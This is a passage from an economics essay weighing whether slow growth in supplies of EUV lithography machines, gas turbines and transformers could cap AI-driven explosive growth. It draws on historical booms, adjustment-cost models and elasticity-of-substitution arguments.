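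The forecast could still come true, since ASML might miss its targets or demand might fall after 2028. But if ASML makes 85 machines in 2027, Dylan Patel's number would require growth to slow to about 7 percent a year after that, while some customers are already asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Patel follows the industry closely and his forecast was reasonable, but within months ASML was planning to expand faster than he had predicted. Investors had made a similar judgement. Analysts at JPMorgan said the pessimists had thought ASML could not grow because its capacity was limited.

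Forecasts for 2030 based on known factories and suppliers leave out expansions that nobody has announced yet, so they tend to be too low while demand is rising. BloombergNEF's figure of 102 GW for turbines has this weakness. Such forecasts can also be too high when a boom ends and companies cancel their projects.

Chipmakers' capacity grows faster than their number of EUV machines, because each new machine processes more wafers than its predecessors. If throughput improved by 5 percent a year, for example, 30 percent more machines would add 36.5 percent more wafer capacity. ASML also sells upgrades for machines its customers already own, so chipmakers can increase output without waiting for new ones. Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of ASML's sales. This exceeded the company's expectations because demand for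 upgrades was strong.

ASML is also a real example of a supplier growing quickly while its customers queue. Its planned EUV supply grows by 30 percent a year but still falls short of demand. Sterling and Vifflin report that customers had already booked nearly all of the expanded capacity through 2027.

### The most complex machine grows fastest

The table brings the growth rates together and separates what companies have delivered from what they intend to do.

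| Equipment | Period | Kind of figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova gas turbines, by number | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | Deliveries | 38% |
| GE Vernova gas turbines, in GW | 2026–2030 | Plan | 11% |
| Siemens Energy gas turbines, in GW | 2026–2028 | Planned capacity | 12–20% |
| World gas turbines, in GW | 2026–2030 | Planned capacity | 11% |
| Power transformers supplied to American buyers | 2019–2025 | Estimated supply | 7% |
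| Siemens Energy transformers and gas-insulated switchgear | 2026–2030 | Planned capacity | 11% |
| GE Vernova air-insulated switchgear | 2025–2026 | Deliveries, partly planned | 17% |
| EUV machines | 2025–2026 | Deliveries, partly expected | about 35% |
| EUV machines | 2026–2028 | Planned capacity | 30% |

Premise 2 is broadly right for turbines and large transformers. Apart from short bursts, their makers have grown or plan to grow at between a quarter and two thirds of the explosive rate. The premise is wrong for EUV machines, at least between 2025 and 2028. EUV machines had seemed the most promising candidate for the limit view, but they are the weakest of the three. The limit view still has some support, since it needs only one essential machine whose output grows too slowly.

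The difficulty of making transformers cannot be the main reason their makers grow by about a tenth a year, although people often explain the equipment backlogs this way. EUV machines are much harder to make than transformers, which are mostly steel, copper and insulation, yet ASML plans to expand nearly three times as fast as Siemens Energy's transformer business. Complexity may still slow an industry down.

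ASML's plan is limited evidence about how fast a whole economy can grow. Two years of 30 percent growth multiply output by only 1.7, and ASML has not promised to sustain that rate for longer. The company is also expanding in a slow-growing economy, where it can recruit engineers from other firms and buy parts from suppliers who have other customers. If all industries tried to grow by 30 percent a year at once, they would compete for the same engineers, steel and machine tools.

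On the other hand, the turbine makers' slow plans may reflect expected demand more than what their factories could do. Siemens Energy expects a world market of 120 GW in 2030. A manufacturer who believes that figure has no reason to help build 191 GW of capacity, so its plans would stay well below 30 percent a year even if it could easily expand faster. But expected demand does not fully explain the slow plans, because meeting it would take capacity growth of 16 percent a year from 2026, and the announced plans add up to 11 percent.

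## Whether slow expansion is chosen or forced

Makers of turbines and large transformers plan to raise output by about 10% a year. Premise 3 is that they cannot expand much faster, but they may be choosing not to because they doubt that demand will last.

Such doubt doesn't support the limit view, because explosive growth would remove most of it. Shortages of specialists and suppliers do support it, at least for the years it takes to train people and equip new suppliers. Production steps that can't be sped up also support it, although they delay growth more than they cap it.

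### The cost of expanding quickly

A firm that expands in a hurry pays more for each addition than one that takes its time. It pays for overtime and rush deliveries, and beginners spoil work when there are too few experienced people to teach them. Economists call this extra expense an adjustment cost and usually assume that it rises with the square of the speed:

extra cost per year = (c / 2) × g² × K

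Here K is the value of the firm's existing plant, g is the fraction by which the firm expands in a year, and c measures how hard it is to expand. Suppose a firm has plant worth $100 million and c is 5. If it expands by 15 percent in a year, it pays $15 million for the new plant and an extra $5.6 million for expanding that quickly. If it expands by 30 percent, it pays $30 million for the plant and an extra $22.5 million. Doubling the speed quadruples the extra cost in that year, but the firm finishes in half the time, so the total extra cost of reaching a given size only doubles.

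It pays to expand until the last dollar of new plant costs as much as it is worth. With the quadratic formula, this happens when

g = (V − 1) / c

where V is today's value of all the profit the firm expects from a dollar of new plant. Say the plant earns 25 cents a year per dollar for as long as the boom lasts and nothing afterwards, and investors want a return of 10 percent. If the boom has a chance p of ending in any given year, V is roughly 0.25 / (0.10 + p).

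| Chance each year that the boom ends | Value of a dollar of new plant | Best speed of expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.50 | 30% a year |
| 5% | $1.67 | 13% a year |
| 10% | $1.25 | 5% a year |
| 15% | $1.00 | no expansion |

Expansion is equally difficult in every row, since c is always 5. A firm that expects the boom to last about ten years expands by 5 percent a year, and the same firm would expand six times as fast if it were certain its customers would stay. The numbers are made up, and a real factory keeps some value after a boom. But an outsider who sees only the 5 percent cannot tell whether the firm doubts that demand will last or finds it hard to expand, because a firm with complete confidence and a c of 30 would also grow by 5 percent a year.

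Uncertainty also slows expansion when a firm can learn more by waiting. A factory might cost $100 million and have even odds of being worth $200 million if the boom lasts or $40 million if it doesn't. Building now gains $20 million on average. If the firm can find out within a year whether the boom will last, and build only if it will, it gains $50 million on average, worth about $45 million today. So the firm waits, even though building now would be profitable on average.

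Makers may also limit expansion to keep prices up. Three companies dominate the market for large turbines, and each knows that adding a lot of capacity would lower the price of everything it sells. This is also a choice, but makers might still make it even if they were confident that demand would be strong.

### Profits and doubts among today's makers

According to Schwartz, margins on distribution transformers rose almost fivefold between 2020 and 2024, more than the fourfold rise for power transformers. Makers that expand slowly despite such margins either find it very hard to expand faster or don't expect the margins to last.

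The timing of transformer makers' investments suggests that expectations mattered a good deal. Schwartz reports that makers became confident enough to expand once government policy and growing electricity use made years of high demand likely and the US Department of Energy had settled its new efficiency standards. The department's first proposal would have forced nearly 95 percent of distribution transformers to switch to amorphous steel cores, which need different production lines. A maker that enlarged its existing lines before the final rule of April 2024 therefore risked adding the wrong kind of capacity. The final rule lets three quarters of the market keep the usual steel.

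Some utilities reduced manufacturers' doubt about demand by committing to volumes years ahead and settling exact specifications 16 weeks before production began. Schwartz found that these utilities coped with the shortage better than others. But the steel used in transformer cores is also scarce. Only one company in North America, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the usual kind, so a transformer maker certain of demand could still run short of it.

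Turbine makers face forecasts that disagree by a factor of two. Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, expects additions of gas-fired power to peak at 96 GW in 2030 and then settle at around 60 GW a year, which factories can already make. A maker that believed this forecast would expect most of the capacity it is now adding to stand idle soon after 2030. Siemens Energy forecasts a market of 110–120 GW a year. A maker that gave the two forecasts equal weight would prepare for about 90 GW a year, less than the 102 GW that announced plans already add up to. That may be why the plans fall short of Siemens Energy's forecast. Luckow adds that local and state resistance to data centres makes American demand uncertain. Americans ordered 51 GW of heavy turbines in 2025, after averaging less than 10 GW a year for two decades.

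Suppliers of EUV machines and parts both doubt their customers' demand estimates and find it difficult to expand. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel says that AI companies know how many chips they need, but Nvidia builds somewhat fewer and some suppliers further down the chain prepare for only half. Even small reductions compound, so if each of four successive suppliers plans for 90 percent of what its customer asks for, the last one prepares for 66 percent of the original demand. Patel says that semiconductor suppliers are cautious because they have lived through earlier booms and busts, and that makers of EUV parts already regard growth from 60 machines a year to 100 as a large expansion.

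Patel also thinks the machines would be hard to scale even if everyone believed the forecasts. Each one contains about 18 curved mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes by stacking extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in any layer ruins the mirror. Sixty machines a year need only about 1,100 mirrors, so the work remains close to a craft. The light source has to hit each falling droplet of tin with a laser three times. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand highly specialised people on this work, and says nobody can train replacements quickly. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands. Taking it apart, flying it to the customer and testing it again then takes many months.

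Yet ASML announced its 30 percent increases only four months after this interview. By then customers had committed to the extra machines, though mirrors had become no easier to make. ASML may have been preparing the expansion for longer, and has yet to deliver most of it. Still, the announcement is hard to explain if difficulty alone had kept the plans so low. Higher margins are a less likely explanation, since Patel says that ASML has never raised its prices by more than the machines have improved.

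### The turbine boom of 1998 to 2002

Turbine makers last faced such a surge at the end of the 1990s, when American companies rushed to build gas-fired power plants and sell the electricity on newly opened markets. Yearly sales passed 60 GW, compared with a peak of 9 or 10 GW in the 1980s, according to RICHES's *Footnote to History*, which draws on a 2011 article in Gas Turbine World. Makers rationed production slots and required reservation agreements with non-refundable deposits, much as they do now.

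The best record of output comes from Greenville, South Carolina, where General Electric (GE), the former parent of GE Vernova, had its main turbine factory. *More than just hot air*, a magazine article from 2001, reports that the factory built 68 turbines in 1996 and expected to build more than 275 in 2001. That is growth of 32 percent a year for five years, slightly more than the explosive rate. GE hired 600 people, bringing the workforce to 2,700, but did not enlarge the plant. Teams of workers looked for whatever held up production. For example, one machine that cut slots in rotors kept blunting its blades, and the cheapest fix was a different lubricant.

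Greenville started from years of slow sales, so some of the increase came from making fuller use of existing equipment. The increase is still striking for a machine that took at least 18 months to build. It also fits the theory that investors doubt demand will last, because GE had raised output in a way it could easily reverse. John Rice, who ran GE's power business, said that GE would cope with a slowdown because it had not expanded the plant.

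The whole power business, which also sold maintenance and other equipment, grew almost as fast. Its revenue rose 31 percent a year between 1999 and 2002, according to figures in GE's 2003 annual report, and its profits quadrupled.

| Year | Revenue of GE's power business | Profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $10.1 billion | $1.5 billion | 15% |
| 2000 | $14.9 billion | $2.5 billion | 17% |
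| 2001 | $20.2 billion | $4.9 billion | 24% |
| 2002 | $22.9 billion | $6.3 billion | 27% |
| 2003 | $18.5 billion | $4.1 billion | 22% |

The machines reached the grid in large numbers. The government table *Electricity-Only Plant Net Summer Capability* implies that the capacity of American oil and gas plants grew by 35 GW in 2001, 46 GW in 2002 and 38 GW in 2003, but only 16 GW in 2004. Industrial Info Resources' *The Status of U.S. Combustion Turbine Generation* (2004) also puts the peak in 2002, with more than 400 new turbines. From 2000 to 2005, the United States added 196.5 GW of gas-fired capacity, more than six times as much as in the previous six years, according to Power Magazine's *Generator Maintenance*.

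Developers had planned more power plants than the country needed. Schaal estimates in *Why it happened?* that they planned 380 GW of new plants for a 750 GW system whose demand grew by 2 or 3 percent a year. According to Platt's *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries*, gas prices then rose, Enron collapsed, regions such as Texas and New England ended up with too many power plants, and lenders withdrew. Owners had meant to run their new combined-cycle plants, an efficient kind that also uses the turbine's exhaust heat, 50 to 70 percent of the time, but EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011) reports that these plants ran about 34 percent of the time in 2003.

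GE's order book was a poor predictor of the fall in turbine demand. Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001) reported in December that GE's top 20 customers, who accounted for 70 percent of demand, had asked to reschedule deliveries. A month later GE (2002) announced record demand and a $28.9 billion power backlog, up 15 percent from a year before. In July GE (2002) announced 2,500 job cuts and forecast that American turbine orders and shipments would fall by 80 percent or more within two years. By the end of 2002 the backlog had fallen to $16.7 billion, according to GE's accounts. GE's worldwide sales of large turbines dropped from 362 in 2002 to 208 in 2003.

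Cancellation fees from customers added $0.9 billion to GE's profit in 2002. Such fees and deposits cover what a maker has spent on a particular order, but they don't guarantee a new factory enough orders for the next twenty years. Today's paid reservations therefore remove only some of the risk of expanding.

A second slump followed in 2017. GE announced 12,000 job cuts and a smaller manufacturing base, and it expected worldwide orders of only 30 GW in 2018, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Global gas turbine orders could be down by 14% in 2018*. People who have seen two booms end this way have good reason to doubt that a third will last.

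GE (2003) reports that its Greenville factory made 244 heavy turbines in 2002. GE Vernova plans to make 70 to 80 a year there from the second half of 2026. The new turbines are much larger, so the drop in their number overstates the drop in capacity. A Greenville turbine from 2001 could supply up to 170,000 homes, or about 180 megawatts at the rate given in GE's *Untangled* (420 megawatts for 400,000 American homes). If the 2002 turbines averaged only half that, their combined capacity was 22 GW, more than GE Vernova now expects to ship in a year from all its factories.

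One factory probably built turbines faster in 2002 than the makers do now, so it is hard to argue that nobody can exceed the current pace. The newest turbines are harder to make, though, and GE Vernova cannot simply rehire the workforce of 2002. After each slump, skilled people left and suppliers closed lines. The shortage of cast blades that BloombergNEF and Musk describe is real, but at least part of it probably results from earlier decisions by companies that did not expect to need the capacity again. The shortage therefore supports the limit view over the next few years, but provides little support for it over twenty years.

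### Polysilicon, from shortage to glut

Polysilicon is the highly purified silicon from which manufacturers make chips and most solar cells. Until the early 2000s a handful of companies made it, mainly for the chip industry, and sold it for around $30 a kilogram. Then subsidies, above all in Germany, created a boom in solar panels. By 2008 some buyers paid more than $400 a kilogram for immediate delivery.

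The established producers had suffered from overcapacity when the chip market slumped, and they expanded cautiously. Many wanted contracts for up to ten years and large advance payments before they would build. Estimates of world output differ, but it was about 30,000 tonnes in 2005, roughly twice that in 2008 and more than 200,000 tonnes in 2011. Output grew about 26 percent a year while the shortage was at its worst, and almost 50 percent a year over the next three years, when the new plants opened.

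Newcomers did much of the expansion in polysilicon production, because high prices persuaded them to learn how to make it. They had good reason to expect difficulty, since polysilicon for solar cells must be at least 99.9999 percent pure and the established companies guarded their methods. The Chinese company GCL opened its first polysilicon plant in 2007 and was among the world's largest producers by 2011.

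The price of polysilicon fell below $20 a kilogram by the end of 2012. Solar companies that had expected supply to stay short had signed long contracts at several times that price. They tried to get out of them, and some went bankrupt. Hemlock Semiconductor, an American producer, spent $1.2 billion on a plant in Tennessee and permanently closed it before it began commercial production. The cautious producers had been right about the risk of expanding.

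The polysilicon precedent counts against the limit view. Prices peaked just before the industry grew fastest, so anyone who judged it in 2008 by its prices and waiting times would have badly underestimated how much it could grow in the next three years. However, a chemical plant is easier to copy than a turbine foundry, and polysilicon was a small industry that could expand without straining the supply of steel or engineers.

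### Ships and aircraft with a guaranteed buyer

In the Second World War, the American government removed most of the doubt about demand. It promised to buy what the factories produced and paid for most of the new aircraft plants. Production rose far faster than 30 percent a year.

| Year | Military aircraft | Merchant ships (million tons of carrying capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 19,000 | 1 |
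| 1942 | 48,000 | 8 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 19 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 16 |

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and sixteen times as many in 1944. Much of the new shipping consisted of Liberty ships, plain cargo vessels of a single design. American yards built 2,710 of them. The first took about eight months to build, but by 1943 the average was around six weeks, because yards welded large sections together beforehand instead of riveting the hull plate by plate.

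Ilzetzki (2023) recalls in *Learning by Necessity* that when President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft in May 1940, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to make them. The industry made nearly twice as many in 1944 alone. Production growth slowed that year largely because the military needed fewer aircraft than it had expected, and each quarterly schedule was lower than the one before.

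Most aircraft makers earned lower margins during the war than before or after it, so high profits don't explain this growth. Under most aircraft contracts, the government reimbursed a company's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each plane. By the end of the war, the law limited the markup to 4 percent. Transformer makers in the 2020s have had soaring margins but no such guarantee, and they have expanded far more slowly. Patriotism and government pressure also contributed to the wartime expansion, but the contrast suggests that companies expand faster when the return on a new factory is safe than when it is high but uncertain.

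### Productivity in plants at full stretch

Ilzetzki asks how a factory that already uses its machines and workers heavily can produce more. Earlier researchers had noticed that aircraft plants needed fewer hours per plane as they built more of them, and concluded that people learn by doing. But the military gave large orders to plants it expected to do well. Ilzetzki shows that the plants with the most experience had already been more productive the year before, so their productivity may have led to their experience rather than resulted from it.

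To avoid this problem, he uses monthly reports from 61 plants that built 83 models of aircraft. He sorts the models into six types, such as bombers, fighters and transports. For each model at each plant, he predicts demand from the number of aircraft of the same type that all other plants were making that month. A shift from fighters to bombers reflected the course of the war and had little to do with how well any plant was run. He can therefore compare plants that received more work for military reasons with plants that received less.

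When demand for a plant's aircraft rose by 1 percent, its productivity rose by about a third of a percent within a year. If that ratio held for large changes, a plant whose orders doubled would get 26 percent more output from its workers and floor space, so it would need only 59 percent more of them. The gains were 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that had been running closest to capacity at the start of the war. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity, since a plant with no spare machines to put to use has to find a better method to meet new orders.

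Plants expanded by fairly ordinary methods. They moved from near-handmade production to assembly lines with standard parts. The busiest plants passed about 10 percent of their working hours to subcontractors within six months of a rise in demand, and managers worked to reduce absence and resignations. Across the industry, hours worked and floor space both grew about two and a half times from January 1942, while the number of aircraft grew three and a half times. Ever longer shifts don't explain this growth, since plants used their machinery less after the end of 1942 and the average working week shortened from nearly 50 hours to about 45.

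This is good evidence that a full factory can still produce more, but weaker evidence about how fast a whole industry can grow. Ilzetzki compares plants with each other, so his estimates leave out anything that affected all of them, such as a general shortage of aluminium. The estimates also come from moderate shifts in demand, and a doubling of orders might produce proportionally smaller gains.

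### How far the wartime comparison goes

Ilzetzki cites estimates that the United States economy had no spare capacity left by 1941, before the largest increases in wartime output. After that, the new workers came mostly from other industries and from outside the labour force, including many women. The millions of unemployed in 1940, whom people who doubt the wartime example usually point to, therefore explain less of the expansion than they seem to.

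A stronger objection is that the wartime goods were simpler. Liberty ships used an old type of piston steam engine, partly because the navy needed the scarce steam turbines and gears for its own vessels. Aircraft were more complicated, but the military agreed to buy standard models and modify them later. An aircraft plant could also teach a new worker to rivet within weeks, while a Zeiss mirror maker takes much longer to train. For machines that require such skilled work, Greenville around 2000 is a better guide than the shipyards. Growth there was about 30 percent a year, far below the wartime rates.

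Premise 3 therefore fails as a general claim about these industries, though it may hold for particular parts. Doubt about demand explains much of the caution among turbine and transformer makers, and probably some of ASML's. The remaining constraint is the time it takes to train specialists and qualify suppliers for the most exacting components, especially blades and mirrors. No one has yet tried to multiply EUV mirror output with a guaranteed buyer, so Patel may be right that it would be difficult even then.

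Wartime production also depended on shrinking other industries. Government purchases rose from 9 percent of American output at the start of the war to 44 percent in 1945. Car makers stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942 and turned to tanks, aircraft engines and bombers. Aircraft output could grow by 80 percent in a year because car output had fallen almost to nothing. Total output grew more slowly, by 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943 on official estimates. Under explosive growth most industries would be expanding at once, so turbine makers could not hire workers from closed car factories and would have to rely on AI systems and robots.

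## When one scarce machine can hold back an economy

Even if turbine makers could not expand by more than 10 percent a year, the rest of the economy could grow faster if buyers found other ways to make electricity. Premise 4 is that they can't, because no alternative would work nearly as well. How easily buyers can replace a machine varies greatly from one machine to another, and economists express it as a number.

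### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily buyers replace one input with another. Suppose the price of turbines rises by 1 percent relative to everything else. If buyers use 2 percent fewer turbines relative to everything else, the elasticity is 2. If they use 0.5 percent fewer, it is 0.5. If they can't cut back, it is zero.

An input that grows more slowly than the rest of the economy is a bottleneck when the elasticity of substitution is below one. Its price then rises by more than its relative quantity falls, so it takes a growing share of spending and its slow growth matters more every year. When the elasticity is above one, buyers switch to other inputs and the scarce input's share shrinks.

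The usual formula for two inputs is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, X is the scarce input, Z is everything else, and σ is the elasticity. X and Z both start at 1, and a is the scarce input's initial share of total cost. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1 / (a/X + (1 − a)/Z).

Suppose the scarce input, X, starts at 5 percent of all costs and grows by 10 percent a year, while everything else, Z, grows by 30 percent. After ten years X is 2.6 and Z is 13.8, so output is 11.3 times its starting level, compared with 13.8 times without the bottleneck. Growth has averaged 27 percent a year, only slightly below the explosive rate. It averages 22 percent in the second decade, by the end of which the scarce input accounts for 60 percent of costs. After that, growth keeps falling towards 10 percent.

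The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after 10 years (start = 1) | Average growth, years 1–10 | Average growth, years 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 13.8 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 12.7 | 29% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 23% | 12% |
| 0 | 2.6 | 10% | 10% |

The scarce machine holds the economy to 10 percent from the first year only in the last row, where buyers have no substitute. People who cite turbine queues as evidence of a limit on growth usually have this case in mind without saying so.

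The example also assumes that producers of the scarce input never speed up, however much they could earn by doing so. With an elasticity of 0.5, the input's price relative to other goods would rise to 19 times its starting level in ten years. Turbine makers have already begun to expand after far smaller price increases, so a nineteenfold increase would very likely lead producers to expand further.

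A share of 5 percent is also high, which favors the limit view. If a complete gas-fired plant costs $1,500 per kilowatt, the roughly 67 GW of turbines the world can make in a year go into plants worth about $100 billion, or roughly 0.1 percent of world output. With a share of 0.1 percent, output would grow by almost 30 percent a year in the first decade and 24 percent in the second, even at an elasticity of 0.3. The relevant share is larger if a shortage of turbines leads to a general shortage of electricity, because the world spends a few percent of its output on electricity.

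### Jones's weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, and his co-authors make the most general argument for the limit view. They treat production as a chain of tasks, all of which the economy needs, and call the scarcest tasks weak links. Their favourite example is the space shuttle Challenger, which a failed rubber seal destroyed in 1986. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) also gives ASML's lithography machines as an example.

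Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the same production function as above, but with many tasks instead of two inputs and an elasticity of 0.3. They ask what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and left the others as they are. If the improved tasks account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so an infinite supply of it would raise output by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work is about a third of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by 19 percent. These gains are surprisingly small, and they would occur only once.

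The figure of 0.3 comes from a survey of research on how easily machines replace workers. Other recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because the estimates also count firms that switch a task from people to machines. They also cite computers as evidence of a low elasticity. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheap.

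Even so, explosive growth remains possible in the model. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and then accelerates without limit before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In slides from May 2026, Jones raises the 2040 figure to 13 percent. Growth takes off so late because automation must first remove the vast majority of the weak links, as Jones writes in the abstract of his essay.

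The weak links in these simulations are jobs that machines cannot yet do. A machine is never the weak link, because the model contains only one kind of capital, which firms can move freely between tasks. A firm short of turbines could in effect turn its lorries into turbines. The simulations therefore cannot show whether a turbine shortage would slow an automated economy. An elasticity of 0.3 between machines and workers also does not measure how well a fuel cell replaces a turbine.

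*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, predicts general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It argues that once robots can do the work, the remaining weak links will be things like energy. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a sympathetic summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, also mentions land and natural resources, which AI cannot create. So people whose growth forecasts differ several-fold agree that physical inputs could be scarce after automation.

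Bottlenecks also attract resources. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, includes workers who move from automated tasks to the ones that still need people. The faster they move, the less the remaining tasks hold back output. Something similar could happen with equipment if engineers whose jobs AI had taken over went to work for turbine makers. At a blade foundry, this would take time because the newcomers would have to learn the trade.

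### Other ways to make electricity

Gas turbines are the most familiar example of a shortage, but they are one of the weaker examples for premise 4 because their buyers want electricity, which many other machines can supply.

Elon Musk and Dylan Patel disagree about whether the shortage of cast blades will hold back AI companies. On Cheeky Pint, Musk concluded from the shortage that they will "hit the wall big time on power generation". When Dwarkesh Patel raised the shortage with Dylan Patel a month later, Dylan Patel replied that there are many other ways to make power, and said "Just be inefficient. It's fine." His examples were turbines derived from aircraft engines, piston engines like those in lorries and ships, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries.

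His argument rests on power being a small part of the cost of AI. He thinks data centres could pay as much as $3,500 per kilowatt for generating equipment, instead of $1,500 for an efficient gas plant. That would add $2 billion, or 4 percent, to the roughly $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. If the price of electricity doubled, the cost of owning and running an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, would rise from $1.40 an hour to $1.50.

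*Thoughts on the AI buildout* applies this to the turbine makers, which together invest about $5 billion a year. If the big technology companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 GW of generation, the extra $100 billion would cover twenty years of that investment.

Willingness to pay helps only if the substitutes exist in quantity. Dylan Patel tracks 16 makers of gas-fired generating equipment and counts hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres, but these are orders, and his figures for the end of the decade are forecasts. What manufacturers have already delivered varies enormously:

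| Alternative | Needs cast turbine blades? | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-derived turbines | Yes | 16 from GE Vernova in the second quarter of 2026, or 0.5 to 0.8 GW at 30 to 50 megawatts each |
| Piston engines | No | More than 70 GW of power plants from the Finnish maker Wärtsilä, over several decades |
| Fuel cells | No | About 1.5 GW from the American maker Bloom Energy, in its whole history up to 2025 |
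| Solar panels | No | About 600 GW worldwide in 2024 |

Aircraft-derived turbines do not answer Musk's objection, since they need cast blades too. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel 2026) reports that Ansaldo Energia is selling turbines in the United States again. This gives buyers a fourth supplier of large machines, but returning manufacturers like Ansaldo also have to find castings. Piston engines and fuel cells avoid the problem, though the fuel cell industry would have to grow many times over to replace even one year's output of turbines.

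Solar is the only alternative considered here that already exceeds gas turbines in scale. Panels produce perhaps 15 percent of their rated power on average, so the 600 GW installed in 2024 supply an average of about 90 GW. The gas turbines the world can make in a year would supply less than that even if they ran nonstop. Annual solar installations grew fivefold between 2019 and 2024, or 38 percent a year, although growth slowed in 2025. This is the clearest recent case of a large energy industry exceeding the explosive rate for several years.

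Solar panels don't produce at night, so a data centre that relies on them needs batteries, extra panels and a lot of land. Musk accepts that solar would work on the ground. He said his company's data centre in Memphis would have been much easier to power with solar if American tariffs on imported panels were not several hundred percent. He estimates that panels cost 25 to 30 cents a watt in China. His other complaints were about permits. Tariffs and permits are serious obstacles for an American company in a hurry, but governments imposed them and could remove them, so they are poor evidence of a limit on physical production.

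The United States is still far from having enough substitutes. American developers installed about 30 GW of large solar farms in 2024, but these supply only 7 or 8 GW on average. Dylan Patel expected the country to add 20 GW of data centres in 2026, and he thinks the world could make 200 GW of AI chips a year by 2030. With cooling and other losses, those chips would need about 250 GW of new generation a year. Turbine makers plan to have capacity for 102 GW by 2030, and other customers want much of it.

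He would get some of the difference from power plants that already exist. The American grid has enough capacity for the hottest days of summer, and much of that capacity is idle the rest of the year. He estimates that data centres could use another 20 percent of the grid, or about 200 GW, if batteries or small backup plants covered the peaks. But American developers added only about 10 GW of grid batteries in 2024, and he concedes that the regulations would be difficult. The 200 GW is also available only once, whereas the chips would need new power every year.

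Musk is probably right that the supply of blades will limit turbine production for the next few years. But power may still not limit AI on Earth, because AI companies can afford much worse ways to make electricity, some of which don't need blades. Dylan Patel's optimism about the late 2020s is plausible but depends on equipment that nobody has delivered yet.

Getting round one shortage can also lead to another. Dylan Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint". About 5,000 people were working on a 1.2 GW data centre in Abilene, Texas, and at that rate 100 GW would need around 400,000 workers. He expects builders to respond by assembling whole rows of servers, with their power and cooling, in Asian factories and shipping them to the site.

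Transformers are harder to avoid than turbines. A solar farm needs them, as does almost anything else that connects to the grid. A data centre with its own generators doesn't need a long high-voltage line, so it can do without some of the largest transformers, but it usually still needs smaller ones. Since the supply of power transformers has also grown slowly, they may be a better example for the limit view than turbines.

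### Three and a half machines per gigawatt

EUV lithography machines are the best case for premise 4, because no other machine prints the finest patterns at a comparable cost. Dylan Patel estimates that making the chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest AI systems each year occupies about three and a half of these machines. Each gigawatt takes about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million passes. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which gives roughly 590,000 passes a year.

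Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion. The machines' share of the cost is even smaller than this suggests, because each machine can be used for many years. If they last ten years, they cost about $120 million per gigawatt, or about a quarter of one percent of the total.

Because the machines make up such a small share of a data centre's cost, each missing one blocks about $14 billion of data centres a year, and no amount of extra spending on buildings or power makes up for it. The small share also makes the shortage worth fixing. If ASML doubled its prices, the cost of a gigawatt of data centres would rise by at most 2.4 percent, so customers could easily afford to pay for new factories, train mirror makers or guarantee orders for a decade. Jones argues more generally that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce.

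ASML has collected little of those returns so far, and the scarcity has instead raised prices further down the supply chain. Some AI companies have agreed to pay up to $2.40 an hour for H100 chips that are a few years old and cost $1.40 an hour to own and run. Dylan Patel suggested that an investor could offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten machines in two years' time, then resell that right when chipmakers became desperate, though he doubted ASML would agree. Dwarkesh Patel replied that ASML would at least learn from the offer how much demand there was.

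How many chips the world can make depends on all the machines in use, not just the year's deliveries. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. If ASML delivers what it plans, they will have about 535 by the end of 2028, an increase of 25 percent a year. Even Dylan Patel's lower forecast of 700 machines by 2030 implies growth of about 20 percent a year. Newer machines also process more wafers. So if ASML's suppliers keep up, an economy with no substitute for EUV could grow at close to the explosive rate for a few years before the machines held it back.

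The substitutes for EUV are poor. Chipmakers can use older lithography machines to make chips of the generation before EUV, as Chinese companies do now. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that this might reduce performance per wafer by only half. Dylan Patel thinks the loss would be far greater, because AI models run on hundreds of chips at once and lose time whenever data moves between them. In his comparison of two recent Nvidia generations running the same models, the newer one can be 20 times as fast, although its basic calculating speed is only two or three times as high. He still thinks companies might return to older chips if they became desperate enough.

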